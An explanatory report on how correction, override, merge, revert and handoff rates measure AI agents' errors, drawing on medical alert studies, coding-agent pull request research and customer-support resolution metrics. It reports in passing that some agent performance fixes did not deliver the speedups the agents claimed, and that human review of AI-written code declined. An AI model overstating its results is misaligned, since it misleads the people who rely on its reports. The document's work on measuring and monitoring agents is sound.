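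A reviewer's overall accuracy can hide this problem. If an agent is right 95% of the time, someone who approves everything without reading it makes the right decision 95% of the time but has a detection rate of zero.

In the extreme case, a reviewer never objects, so the correction rate is zero and the formula gives an error rate of zero or less regardless of the agent's quality. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an ordering agent for a coffee brand. The agent's automatic quality gate passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, but human review confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. The gate responded only to operational failures and a few fixed rules, so it could not have caught other kinds of defects.

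If people reviewed 100 outputs and corrected none, the underlying correction rate could still be about 3%. If reviewers detect 15% of errors, the true error rate could then be 20%.

The formula can also give an impossible error rate. If the correction rate is 3% and the assumed false-correction rate is 4%, the estimate is negative. Edwards and colleagues treat such a result as a sign that the assumed rates don't fit the data.

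The estimated error rate will be too low if test errors are easier to catch than real ones. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of the mistakes in a test but only 20% of those in real work. If the agent is wrong 10% of the time and nobody corrects acceptable outputs, the correction rate is 2%. Dividing that by the 60% catch rate from the test gives an estimated error rate of 3.3%, a third of the true rate.

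Test designers often have good reasons to choose clear errors. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) planted false scores among an AI system's ratings of teaching videos to see whether experts would notice. Each false score was at least two points off on a five-point scale. The researchers also removed any that needed outside knowledge to verify, or on which expert opinion was unclear, leaving 26 of 34. These choices make the test fair to the experts, but experts would probably detect a smaller share of subtle or debatable errors.

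Reusing rates measured on another agent is risky for the same reason. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two language models on biology questions, with a third model as judge. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of judge error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, because the judge was much worse at telling right from wrong in Gemma's answers.

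**Detection varies by reviewer or severity.** Suppose one worker catches 80% of errors and another catches 20%. A test that gives them equal numbers of drafts will measure an average detection rate of 50%. If the less careful worker handles 90% of the real drafts, the actual detection rate is 26%, and a team that relies on the 50% figure will estimate about half the true error rate.

An average can also hide a change in the kind of error. Suppose small slips affect 9% of an agent's drafts and reviewers catch 60% of them. Serious mistakes affect 1%, and reviewers catch only 10% of those because spotting one requires opening the customer's account. The correction rate is 5.5%. If a new version halves the small slips and doubles the serious mistakes, the correction rate falls to 2.9%. A team can detect such a change by estimating error rates separately for each level of severity, if it has enough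 examples of each.

**Some errors can't be seen during review.** An agent promises that a new lamp will arrive on Friday, and the worker approves the reply because it matches the stock record, but the record is wrong. If 5% of outputs contain visible errors and another 5% contain hidden ones, adjusting the correction rate by a detection rate measured only on visible errors will give an estimated error rate of 5%, half the true rate.

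Even expert labels are incomplete. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently look for defects in 80 of the ordering agent's conversations. One flagged 15 and the other 9, with 8 in common. In seven of the eight disagreements, one person had missed a real defect.

### What overrides mean in medicine

Medical researchers have studied this problem on a large scale. Prescribing software warns clinicians about allergies, dangerous drug combinations and unsuitable doses, and clinicians can override the warnings. Researchers later read patients' charts and judge whether the clinicians were right. The alert corresponds to the agent's output, and the override to the human correction.

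Two types of warning can have nearly the same override rate but very different error rates. In one group of outpatient practices, clinicians overrode 78% of warnings based on kidney function and 77% of allergy warnings. Reviewers judged 12% of the kidney overrides appropriate, compared with 92% of the allergy overrides. Clinicians therefore wrongly dismissed about 69% of all the kidney warnings and rightly dismissed about 71% of all the allergy warnings.

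Across all types of alert in those practices, clinicians overrode 53%, and reviewers judged about half of the overrides they examined appropriate. At a 793-bed teaching hospital, the figures were 73% and about 60%. Results for single types of alert vary just as widely. PSNet (2019), a US government website on patient safety, summarizes a study of more than 150,000 drug-allergy warnings. Clinicians overrode 81% of them for inpatients and 77% for outpatients, and reviewers agreed with more than 96% of the overrides. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, primary-care clinicians overrode 60% of warnings about drug interactions, and reviewers judged 68% of a sample of 496 overrides appropriate. The sample came from the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, so it may not represent the rest.

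A wrong override can harm patients. In six intensive care units, reviewers found possible or definite drug-related harm after 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones.

These studies mostly reviewed overrides, which leaves out the alerts that clinicians accepted. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, examined both in a Korean emergency department, which makes it possible to fill in all four outcomes:

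| | Overridden | Not overridden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alerts | 340 | 14 | 354 |
| Relevant alerts | 15 | 13 | 28 |
| All alerts | 355 | 27 | 382 |

The doctors overrode 92.9% of the alerts, almost exactly the share that were irrelevant (92.7%). They overrode 96% of the irrelevant alerts (*d*), but also 15 of the 28 relevant ones, or 54% (*f*). These rates are rough because the study covered 20 kinds of alert that doctors often overrode, and its reviewers often disagreed about whether a doctor had responded appropriately.

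The hospital's log was much less accurate. It listed 182 of the 382 alerts as not overridden, but in at least 155 of those cases the doctor re-entered the same prescription within 48 hours. In the log, 7% of overridden alerts were relevant, compared with 7.7% of the others. Logged overrides were therefore almost useless for telling which alerts were relevant, and the estimator would have failed because *d* and *f* were nearly equal.

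These figures don't carry over directly to people who review an agent's work. A doctor who sees an alert has usually already decided what to prescribe and can override the alert to go ahead. Someone reviewing an agent's draft may have no plan, and correcting the draft takes more work than approving it. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that frequent false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians miss the alerts that matter. That habit raises the override rate, but people reviewing an agent whose work is usually good are more likely to develop a habit of approving it, which lowers the correction rate.

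A medication alert also contains one narrow claim that a reviewer can later check against a chart. An agent's reply or code change can be wrong in many ways, and there may be no comparable record of what it should have been.

The design of the review step probably matters in both settings. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital system in which mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped 1%. The hospital used different alert levels for different kinds of problem, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from presentation.

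## What do acceptance, merge and revert rates show about coding agents?

Coding agents leave a fuller record than most other agents, because open-source projects publish proposed changes, reviews and later edits along with their code. The rates researchers have calculated from these records are good evidence of whether people find an agent useful, but much weaker evidence of whether its code is correct.

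### Accepted suggestions and felt productivity

GitHub's 2022 study *Measuring GitHub Copilot's Impact on Productivity* tested whether acceptance rates reflect how productive programmers feel when using Copilot. It matched four weeks of usage data to survey answers from 2,047 people using a free preview version. They rated 12 statements, such as "I am more productive when using GitHub Copilot", from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a productivity score.

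Of all the usage measures, acceptance rate correlated most strongly with how productive people felt, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Differences in acceptance rate therefore account for only about 6% of the variation in how productive people felt (0.24 squared is about 0.06).

Persistence did worse, and longer intervals generally did worse than shorter ones. This surprised the researchers, who had designed the measure to capture Copilot's lasting effect on the code. The result makes sense if programmers value suggestions they later rewrite.

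The study supports using acceptance rate as a rough gauge of whether people find a coding tool helpful. It doesn't show that accepted code is correct, because nobody checked the code. The link between acceptance rates and usefulness ratings may partly reflect enthusiasm, since someone who likes Copilot may accept more of its suggestions and rate it more highly.

People can also misjudge how much a tool helps them. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. It randomly assigned each of 246 tasks to either allow or forbid AI use. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, though they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs and lost time reading and cleaning up what it wrote.

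METR began a larger trial with newer tools later in 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers who had taken part in the first trial now finished about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, although both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. METR thought the true gains were probably larger, because many developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and those were likely to be the ones where it helped most. The original slowdown is therefore a poor guide to current agents. The gap between felt and measured speed is still a reason to be careful with any rate supported mainly by its agreement with users' opinions.

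Some engineering managers were already losing interest in acceptance rates by then. In LeadDev's *The rise – and looming fall – of acceptance rate* (2025), Laura Tacho of DX, a company that measures software teams' work, says the rate was useful when companies were asking whether AI coding tools worked at all, and matters less now that they know. Sabrina Farmer, GitLab's chief technology officer, calls acceptance only the entry point into a company's code, and argues that companies also need to track how the code changes and what reaches production.

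### Merge rates

For an agent that writes whole changes, the closest equivalent to the acceptance rate is the merge rate, the share of its pull requests that maintainers merge. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 567 pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code in 157 projects with 567 that the same developers had made without it in the same projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of the agent-assisted requests and 91.0% of the others.

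Matching the requests by author and project makes this a fairer comparison than most. But the developers chose which tasks to give Claude Code, and they may have thrown away bad attempts before opening a pull request. The 83.8% success rate covers only the work they submitted, and the rate for everything they asked Claude Code to do could be much lower.

A merged request counts as a success in the merge rate even if someone had to fix a bug in it first. Of the merged agent-assisted requests, 54.9% went in as first submitted, compared with 58.5% of the other merged requests. Of all requests, merged or not, about 46% of the agent-assisted ones and 53% of the others were merged without revision. Bug fixes were the most common kind of revision to the agent-assisted requests, at 47.7%.

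Most larger studies use AIDev, a public dataset of agents' pull requests on GitHub, the website where many software projects keep their code. Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, calculated merge rates for 33,596 of these requests. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, used the same dataset but kept only requests that somebody had merged or closed, that had at least one human comment, and that came from more popular projects. That left 9,799 requests and a different ranking:

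| Agent | Merge rate, all 33,596 requests | Merge rate, 9,799 closed requests with a human comment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 83% | 71% |
| Cursor | 65% | 71% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 61% |
| Devin | 54% | 54% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43% | 59% |

Codex's lead over Copilot shrinks from 40 percentage points to 12, and Cursor matches Codex. This is partly because the larger set includes undecided requests, which count as rejections. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) found that 6.9% of the 33,596 requests were still open, and that Copilot had an unusually large share of open requests.

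The mix of tasks affects merge rates too. Ehsani and colleagues found that maintainers merged 84% of the agents' documentation changes, 64% of their bug fixes and 55% of their attempts to make software faster.

### What a rejection means

It is tempting to read a rejected pull request as a person's verdict that the agent got something wrong. Peralta and colleagues tested this by reading 717 requests from their set, 353 rejected and 364 merged, along with the comments, automated test results and later changes. Two people classified each request independently. They sorted the rejections into three groups:

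| Reason for rejection | Number | Share | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear agent failure | 126 | 35.7% | Tests fail, or a reviewer says the change doesn't work |
| Workflow | 110 | 31.2% | The request duplicates another, a different change replaces it, or it goes inactive |
| Unexplained | 117 | 33.1% | Somebody closes it without comment |

Agent failure therefore explains at least 35.7% of these rejections, and could explain up to 68.8% if every unexplained rejection was also due to agent failure. Maintainers rejected about 37% of the 9,799 requests. If the sample is representative, they rejected between 13% and 25% of all requests because the agent had failed.

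The mix of reasons for rejection also differs between agents. Clear failures made up 48% of Codex's rejections but 24% of Devin's. One agent could therefore have twice as many clear failures as another with the same rejection rate.

Some pull requests are counted as rejected even though no human decided to reject them. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, studied 1,262 pull requests in which agents tried to make software faster. Devin, one of the agents, closed 37 of its own requests for inactivity, and no person had written anything on 26 of them. For example, Devin proposed a change to how an availability page loads in Cal.com, a scheduling program. Nobody commented, and Devin closed the request almost nine days after opening it. A merge rate counts that as a rejection, even though it's possible that nobody looked at the code.

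Unexplained rejections are common in the other studies too. Watanabe and colleagues found no explanation for 64% of the 92 rejected requests they examined, and Qi and colleagues found no stated reason for 61% of 480. Rejections would be better evidence of errors if reviewers had to pick a reason when they close a request.

Agents also review other people's code. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) found in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* that developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers, compared with 56.5% of those from human reviewers. Of the conversations that AI reviewers started, 85% to 87% ended after the first comment. Developers probably thought some suggestions were wrong and may have ignored others that were fair but minor, but the adoption rate doesn't distinguish between these cases.

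### What a merge means

Peralta and colleagues also looked at how much help the 364 merged requests had needed. In 28, the agent revised its work after a reviewer gave feedback. In another 28, a reviewer added their own changes before the merge. Together these make up 15.4% of the total. Another 5.5% had too little evidence to tell, and the remaining 79.1% showed no sign of either kind of help.

Reviewers who stepped in mostly added missing tests, corrected the settings for automated checks or enforced the project's conventions, and less often repaired the main function of the code. Nearly all of this work was on requests from Copilot and Devin. Reviewers were involved in 29 of Copilot's 49 merged requests, 25 of Devin's 107 and 1 of Codex's 167.

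This doesn't establish that Codex's code needed less correction, since people may have merged some of it unread. Who does the merging may also explain part of the difference. Codex opens pull requests from the account of the person running it, who can often merge them too. In the study by Qi and colleagues, Codex's operators merged 81% of its successful requests themselves. Copilot and Devin use their own accounts, so somebody else has to decide whether to merge.

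Among the agents whose operators can merge the agent's work themselves, operators merged 306 of the performance fixes. They merged 209 of these within an hour, and 97% of those quick merges had no written comment from a person. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) found a similar pattern in a separate sample of performance changes. The median wait for requests that maintainers merged was 0.03 hours (about two minutes) when an agent wrote the request and 2.65 hours when a person did.

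One of the quick merges involved a program that draws pictures of sound. Codex wrote a change meant to store some calculations so that the program wouldn't repeat them every time the user zoomed in. The project's owner merged it four minutes later. But the new code never set a value it needed to recognise audio it had already processed, so the program kept repeating the calculations.

Qi and colleagues then timed the software before and after 30 of the merged fixes. They counted a fix as successful if it made the program at least 5% faster and matched any figure the agent had claimed. Of the 30 fixes, 18 succeeded, 3 made the program faster but fell short of the claim, and 9 made no significant difference or slowed it down. Fourteen of the 30 fixes also changed how the program behaved on inputs that its tests didn't cover, which may or may not have mattered to users.

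The sample includes only fixes that came with a change to the tests and could be run in isolation, so these proportions may not hold for merged fixes in general. Still, maintainers did merge some performance fixes that didn't improve performance.

A rougher check of 23 rejected fixes confirmed the claimed improvement fully in 6 and partly in 4. Two of those 10 broke something else, but maintainers probably rejected at least a few changes that worked.

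### The same agent in different projects

Qi and colleagues also compared the 625 merged performance fixes with the 480 rejected ones. Acceptance differed greatly with how the project had treated agents in the past, but not clearly with the type of problem or whether the fix included a test. The researchers ranked the fixes by the share of earlier agent requests that the project had merged, and divided them into five groups. From the group with the lowest share to the group with the highest, acceptance was 33%, 43%, 70%, 74% and 80%.

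The link held after the researchers accounted for which agent wrote the fix and for the fix's size and content. But this doesn't prove that maintainers' attitudes decide the outcome, because some projects may get better changes from agents by giving them easier work or clearer instructions.

Under either explanation, the merge rate can change during a staged rollout even if the agent doesn't. Suppose a company first tries an agent on the 20% of its projects most open to AI and sees a merge rate of 80%. If its projects resemble the five groups, and each contributes the same number of requests, the overall merge rate falls to 60% when the company extends the agent to the rest. To compare two versions of an agent, the company should assign both to requests within the same projects.

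Maintainers also seem to prefer fixes that replace existing code. Deletions made up 26% of the changed lines in merged fixes, compared with 15% in rejected ones, and the difference held within individual agents and projects. Such fixes are often easier to read and maintain than ones that add a new mechanism. The preference is reasonable, but merge rates partly reflect it, so they don't measure only whether fixes are correct.

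### Reverts at a company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

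The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, though it should have risen if the extra code had been much worse. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same project during the two weeks after merging AI-written code. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right.

But they counted how many requests were themselves reverts, not how many requests developers later reverted. Suppose a company handles 1,000 requests in a month and 20 of them, or 2%, are reverts. If it then handles 2,000 and 30 are reverts, the share drops to 1.5%, but the company has 50% more reverts. Similarly, He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer opened 1.8 times as many requests as before and 1.4 times as many reverts.

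The checks before merging had also changed. The share of requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The merge rate fell only from 91% to 85%, so anyone tracking it alone would have missed this change in review.

People may also review AI-written code less often elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects for AI research and development. People reviewed about 80% of the requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-written requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a small number of very active contributors may account for it.

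### Why a revert is an imperfect sign of a defect

A revert is in some ways stronger evidence than a rejection, because someone has made the effort to remove code that the project had already accepted. But developers also revert code that works. They may have merged it too early, changed their minds about a feature or chosen a different design. Nachuma and Zibran therefore decided against using reverts as a main outcome.

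Developers can also repair a faulty change without reverting it. Suppose two teams each merge 1,000 changes from the same agent, and 50 of each team's changes contain a defect. One team usually restores the old code before investigating, so it reverts 40 of the faulty changes and patches the rest. The other prefers to patch and reverts only 10. Their revert rates are 4% and 1%, although the agent made the same number of mistakes for both.

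A defect that nobody notices leads to neither a revert nor a patch. The formula for correction rates also applies to revert rates, with *d* as the chance that a team reverts a faulty change and *f* as the chance that it reverts a sound one. Both depend on the team's habits and on how much people use the code.

To find reverts, Kraishan checked the file that each pull request had changed most and counted any later change to it whose description looked like a revert. This method misses cases where a developer rewrites the code without describing the change as a revert. It could also count a revert against an agent when somebody reverts a different change to the same file, which is more likely in files that many people edit.

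Of the five agents Kraishan compared, Devin had the highest revert rate and Codex the lowest, at about half the human rate. Codex may write more reliable code, but people may also give it safer tasks, or its changes may go into less active parts of a project. Kraishan's comparison can't distinguish between these explanations because the tasks weren't randomly assigned.

### How long agents' code lasts

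Another approach is to measure how long the code stays unchanged. Published studies disagree about whether agents' code lasts longer than human code, about as long, or not as long. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, investigated whether the agents or the studies' methods explain the disagreement. They took 854,139 lines of code from 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 projects and analysed them in 88 ways, each of which a careful researcher might have chosen.

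Some seemingly minor choices have large effects, such as whether to count files that were copied from elsewhere or generated by a program. Developers replace these files all at once. The files held 34% of the lines in the human requests but under 4% of the lines in the agents' requests. Including them made human code look much less durable, raising the share of human lines that later changed from 30% to 50%, while the agents' share stayed at about 23%.

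Results also depend on how much weight very large pull requests get. *Will It Survive?* (2026), an earlier study of the same projects, gave every pull request equal weight and found that agents' lines of code were about 17% less likely than human lines to change at any given time. When it gave every line equal weight instead, a few very large pull requests dominated the figures, and it found no clear difference.

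Whether Devin's code appeared to change sooner than human code depended mostly on how the researchers calculated uncertainty. They compared the two across projects in 22 ways. When they treated each line as separate evidence, Devin's code appeared to change sooner in 15 of the comparisons. But a single edit can change hundreds of lines at once. After the researchers allowed for this, Devin's code still changed sooner in only 3 comparisons, which is no more than chance would produce.

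None of the 22 versions of the comparison between Devin and people working on the same projects showed a significant difference. This is weak evidence that Devin's code lasts as long as human code, because only 31 projects contained both, so the analysis could have missed any difference smaller than about threefold.

The results were more consistent for agents that developers direct more closely, such as Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code. Their code lasted longer than human code in the same projects in 21 of 22 estimates, and 11 of those differences were statistically significant. In the median estimate, the agents' lines were 23% less likely to change at any given time. Much of this result comes from Copilot, and the separate estimates for the other three agents are too uncertain to establish whether their code lasts longer than human code or not as long.

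People may leave code unchanged because it works or because nobody uses it, so code that lasts isn't necessarily good. The size of a pull request can also make later maintenance look lighter than it is. Kraishan counted the later commits (saved sets of changes) that touched each request's main file and divided by the number of lines the request had changed. The median was 0.5 commits per 100 lines for Claude Code and 5.3 for people, which makes Claude Code's work look ten times easier to maintain. But the median Claude Code request changed 495 lines, while the median human request changed 52. Three later commits to requests of those sizes would give scores of 0.6 and 5.8, so request size could explain almost the whole gap.

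Even when a line does change, the reason usually isn't a mistake. Rahman and colleagues sorted 5,303 later commits by purpose, using language models whose errors they had measured against human judgements. About 24% of the commits fixed a defect, and the share was almost the same for code from Devin, the more closely directed agents and people. Simple keyword rules gave higher figures of 31% to 36%, partly because they relied on developers' own labels. One commit labelled "fix" only tidied the style of some of Devin's code to satisfy an automated check. A team that treated every later commit as a correction would count about four times as many corrections as there were defect fixes.

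## What do handoff rates show about customer support agents?

Developers can read a coding agent's work before they merge it. When a support agent answers customers directly, often only the customer sees the reply, and they asked because they didn't know the answer. Customers notice when a reply makes no sense, but their detection rate is low for plausible errors, such as a misstated refund policy.

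Support teams therefore watch the handoff rate. A low rate can mean that the agent solved people's problems or that they gave up.

### Handoff, containment, deflection and resolution

Companies use several related terms, sometimes interchangeably:

- A *handoff*, which many companies call an escalation, passes the conversation from the agent to a person.
- *Containment* means that the conversation ends without a handoff. An agent that hands off 25% of conversations contains the other 75%.
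- *Deflection* means that a request that would otherwise have gone to staff never reaches them, for instance because the customer found a help article.
- *Resolution* means that the customer no longer has the problem.

Zendesk's *Ticket deflection vs. resolution* gives an invented example of the difference between deflecting a request and resolving it. In the example, 1,500 employees read an article about resetting passwords and don't file a request for help, so a deflection count shows 1,500 successes. But only 1,200 of them reset their passwords. Another 200 contact the IT department within a day, and 100 give up.

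In practice the terms overlap. TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), an audit of the IRS, the US tax agency, by its inspector general, describes a "resolved or deflected" code that staff use when they close a chat. The code covers both people who got an answer and people whom staff sent to another department. Salesforce's *AI Customer Service Automation in Australia* warns buyers that "handled by AI" can include cases the AI attempted and then passed to a person. Microsoft's *Deflection overview* says each organisation may define deflection in its own way.

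### Who starts a handoff

Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agents*, a guide to the company's software for building agents, separates handoffs by cause:

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| The customer asks for a person | The customer types "Transfer me to an agent" |
| The agent gets stuck | The agent fails three times at the same task |
| A fixed rule applies | The customer wants to transfer more than $25,000 |

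The rate of handoffs from stuck agents is the closest to a correction rate, because these handoffs usually mean the agent couldn't do its job. A rise in this rate is a good reason to look for a fault.

When a fixed rule determines which requests go to a human, the handoff rate mostly reflects the rule and the mix of requests. For example, if the rule sends large transfers to a human, the rate rises when more customers want to move large sums, even though the agent is working as the company intended.

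A customer's request for a person is harder to interpret because it may follow a bad answer or come before the agent has answered anything. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a poll of 1,001 US adults in which more than half said they had tried to get around a chatbot. Parloa, which sells support agents, commissioned the poll. Salesforce ran an agent on its own help site for a year before it began separately counting customers who immediately ask for a person.

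Laws can also change handoff rates. From 1 January 2027, Californians will have the right to speak to a human customer service agent, according to Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026), which quotes Ars Technica. Companies must provide one within 15 minutes or schedule the conversation within one business day. Handoffs in California could rise that month even if the AI agents perform no worse than before.

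An agent may be right to hand off a hard case. Suppose an agent passes 100 disputed card payments to staff each week, and staff settle 90 of them. A new version handles all 100 itself and settles 30. Handoffs fall by 100 a week, but 60 more customers are left with an unsolved problem. To check whether its agent hands off the right cases, a team can ask staff to mark the ones the agent should have handled alone.

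### When a customer simply leaves

Providers' definitions of a resolved conversation differ most in how they count customers who stop replying. The pricing page for Fin, Intercom's support agent, describes two kinds of resolution. A resolution is confirmed if the customer replies with something like "Ok thanks", and assumed if the customer gets an answer and then doesn't respond for 24 hours. Assumed resolutions include customers who leave in frustration, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands them to a person. Intercom charges $0.99 for either kind, and removes the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help.

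Zendesk, which sells a competing agent, waits 72 hours and then uses a language model to assess from the conversation whether the agent solved the problem. Zendesk records a "verified resolution" if the model classifies the problem as solved, and a "contained resolution" otherwise.

On its help site, Salesforce counts any interaction that ends without a handoff as a resolution, but it also tracks how many customers confirm that the agent solved their problem. Microsoft's software records an "implied" resolution when a session times out and the agent isn't waiting for the customer's input.

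The providers also define abandonment differently. Sher, in *Fin AI Agent reporting*, counts people who leave before Fin could provide an answer, while Salesforce's help site counts only those who leave before asking a question.

| Provider | Customer gets an answer and leaves | Customer leaves earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Fin | Resolved after 24 hours | Abandoned if Fin hasn't answered |
| Zendesk | Verified or contained resolution after 72 hours | Not a resolution if the agent only made small talk |
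| Salesforce (own help site) | Resolved | Abandoned if the customer hasn't asked a question |
| Microsoft | Resolved if the agent isn't waiting for input | Abandoned if the agent is waiting for input |

So all four count as successes at least some customers who leave without saying whether the answer helped. Intercom put Fin's average resolution rate at 67% in March 2026, but that figure includes such customers.

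Under the Fin and Microsoft rules, the agent's last message can determine whether a conversation counts as a success. Suppose a customer with two open orders writes that a lamp hasn't arrived. The conversation counts as a success if the agent guesses the wrong order and gives its delivery date before the customer leaves, but not if the agent asks which order the customer means and the customer then leaves.

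A provider can also change its formula. Until May 2026, Zendesk's automated resolution rate included only verified resolutions. It now also includes contained ones, according to *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026). For a company with 400 verified and 150 contained resolutions in 1,000 conversations, the rate would rise from 40% to 55% without any change in the agent. Zendesk reclassified up to two years of old conversations, so trends on its dashboard should remain comparable, but figures that a company saved before the change won't match. Zendesk still charges only for verified resolutions, so the number of resolutions billed is a stricter measure of success than the new rate.

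Intercom counts a conversation as resolved if a staff member joins after Fin has answered but before the customer asks for more help, so a human correction can count as a success for Fin. In *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, a February 2025 post on Intercom's user forum, bosbeest complained that conversations counted as assumed resolutions even when staff had seen Fin give wrong answers and stepped in before the customer could ask for a person.

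Another forum post, *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, describes a customer's check of 40 conversations. Intercom's software had marked 16 as resolved by Fin, but the customer judged that Fin hadn't solved 9 of those, which would cut the resolution rate from 40% to 17.5% (7 of 40). The sample is tiny and comes from someone already unhappy with the metric, so it shows that the problem can be large but not how common it is.

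### One thousand conversations

Suppose an agent has 1,000 conversations, and the company checks every channel for a week to see who comes back with the same problem:

| What happened | Conversations | Back within a week |
|---|---|---|
| The agent handed the customer to a person | 250 | 10 |
| The customer confirmed that the problem was solved | 300 | 20 |
| The customer got an answer and left in silence | 350 | 130 |
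| The customer abandoned the conversation before getting an answer | 100 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 |

Of the 250 handoffs, 80 followed a rule that the company had set. The company can now calculate its success rate in several ways:

| What counts as a success | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any conversation without a handoff | 750 of 1,000 | 75% |
| Confirmed, silent, or handed off under a rule | 730 of 1,000 | 73% |
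| Confirmed or silent, ignoring abandoned conversations | 650 of 900 | 72% |
| Confirmed or silent | 650 of 1,000 | 65% |
| Confirmed or silent, and not back within a week | 500 of 1,000 | 50% |
| Confirmed | 300 of 1,000 | 30% |
| Confirmed, and not back within a week | 280 of 1,000 | 28% |

The agent probably solved between 28% and 50% of the problems. The lower figure counts the 280 customers who confirmed that their problem was solved and didn't return, if we trust their answers. The upper figure adds the 220 who left without confirming and didn't return, though they may have been satisfied, given up or gone to a competitor.

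The company could narrow the range by contacting 50 of those 220 at random. If all 50 reply and 30 say that the agent solved their problem, the estimate is 41% (280 plus 60% of 220, out of 1,000), with a 95% range of about 38% to 44%. But many won't reply, and some who say yes will have believed a wrong answer.

### What silence hides

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has a chatbot that gives preprogrammed answers about tax debts, without generative AI. People who need more help can join a queue to chat with staff. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which audits the IRS, counted 635,684 staff chats between February 2023 and the end of 2024, and 46% of them ended as resolved. In 136,838 cases, the taxpayer left before reaching anyone. Leaving these chats out, as the IRS does in its own analysis, would raise the resolution rate to 58%.

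These people had already moved on from the chatbot, so a simple handoff count could include them even though no person helped them. Under Microsoft's definition, a session likewise counts as escalated whether or not the customer reaches a member of staff. The IRS figures are rough because some chats had several closing codes and others had none. One report listed a single employee as handling 603 chats at once.

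The chatbot failed to recognise or adequately answer 44 of the 53 keywords the auditors typed in. It also asked people who finished without going to staff whether the information had helped, and told them that the IRS was collecting their answers to improve the service. But officials told the auditors that they neither collected nor reviewed the answers.

The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025) found that the agency's main phone line received about 94 million calls in the year to September 2025. Automation handled 37% and employees 35%, while callers abandoned 25% and the remaining 3% got a busy signal. In a survey after the call, 87% of respondents said the agency had resolved their issue on first contact. Only people who had spoken to an employee could take the survey, so the result doesn't cover the 35 million calls that automation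 handled.

The auditors concluded that the agency's published phone figures were accurate, but an accurate count of calls that never reached an employee doesn't show how many callers got what they needed. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS, likewise says the IRS's planned new measure must capture whether the taxpayer's issue was resolved.

Repeat contacts are better evidence than silence, provided the company also checks other channels. Fin's rule removes a resolution only if the customer returns to the same conversation, but a dissatisfied customer may prefer to phone. *Customers are not forgiving of chatbots after a negative experience* (Gibson, 2026) reports a survey by the research firm Gartner in which only 27% of customers were willing to try a chatbot again after a bad experience. Survey answers may differ from behavior, but the result suggests that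 many unhappy customers won't return to the chat.

A company can find customers who come back on a different channel by matching its records. One participant in an Intercom forum discussion started by evidueMaker (2026), *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, described how. The team exports the conversations that Fin resolved, matches them to emails and calls from the same customers, and flags any contact within 72 hours and then within seven days. Someone then reads a sample to separate old problems from new ones.

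Nobody in that discussion had measured the rate across channels. One participant, whose company has about 2,000 conversations a month, had audited Fin's resolutions a few times and typically found only a handful where the customer was still struggling. In most of those, Fin had given a good answer that the customer didn't follow or didn't like. This is one user's impression, but it is a reason not to assume that most silent customers are unhappy.

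A company can't detect an error that the customer is happy with by tracking silence or repeat contacts. Few people complain about a refund they weren't entitled to, so an agent that approves refunds against company policy could have a high resolution rate. A customer may also leave satisfied because the agent said a refund was on its way, when the payment had failed. To catch either mistake, the company has to check what the agent said against company policy and payment records.

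A request can be counted as resolved automatically because staff have not yet replied. Under Zendesk's earlier rules, an automatic email suggesting a help article could count as a resolution if the customer clicked the link and neither the customer nor staff replied within 72 hours. A user commenting on Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions* checked 100 requests and found that about 30% had not really been resolved automatically. The user pointed out that staff may take more than 72 hours to reply in busy seasons. A backlog could therefore raise the number of automated resolutions reported.

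### Companies that changed their approach

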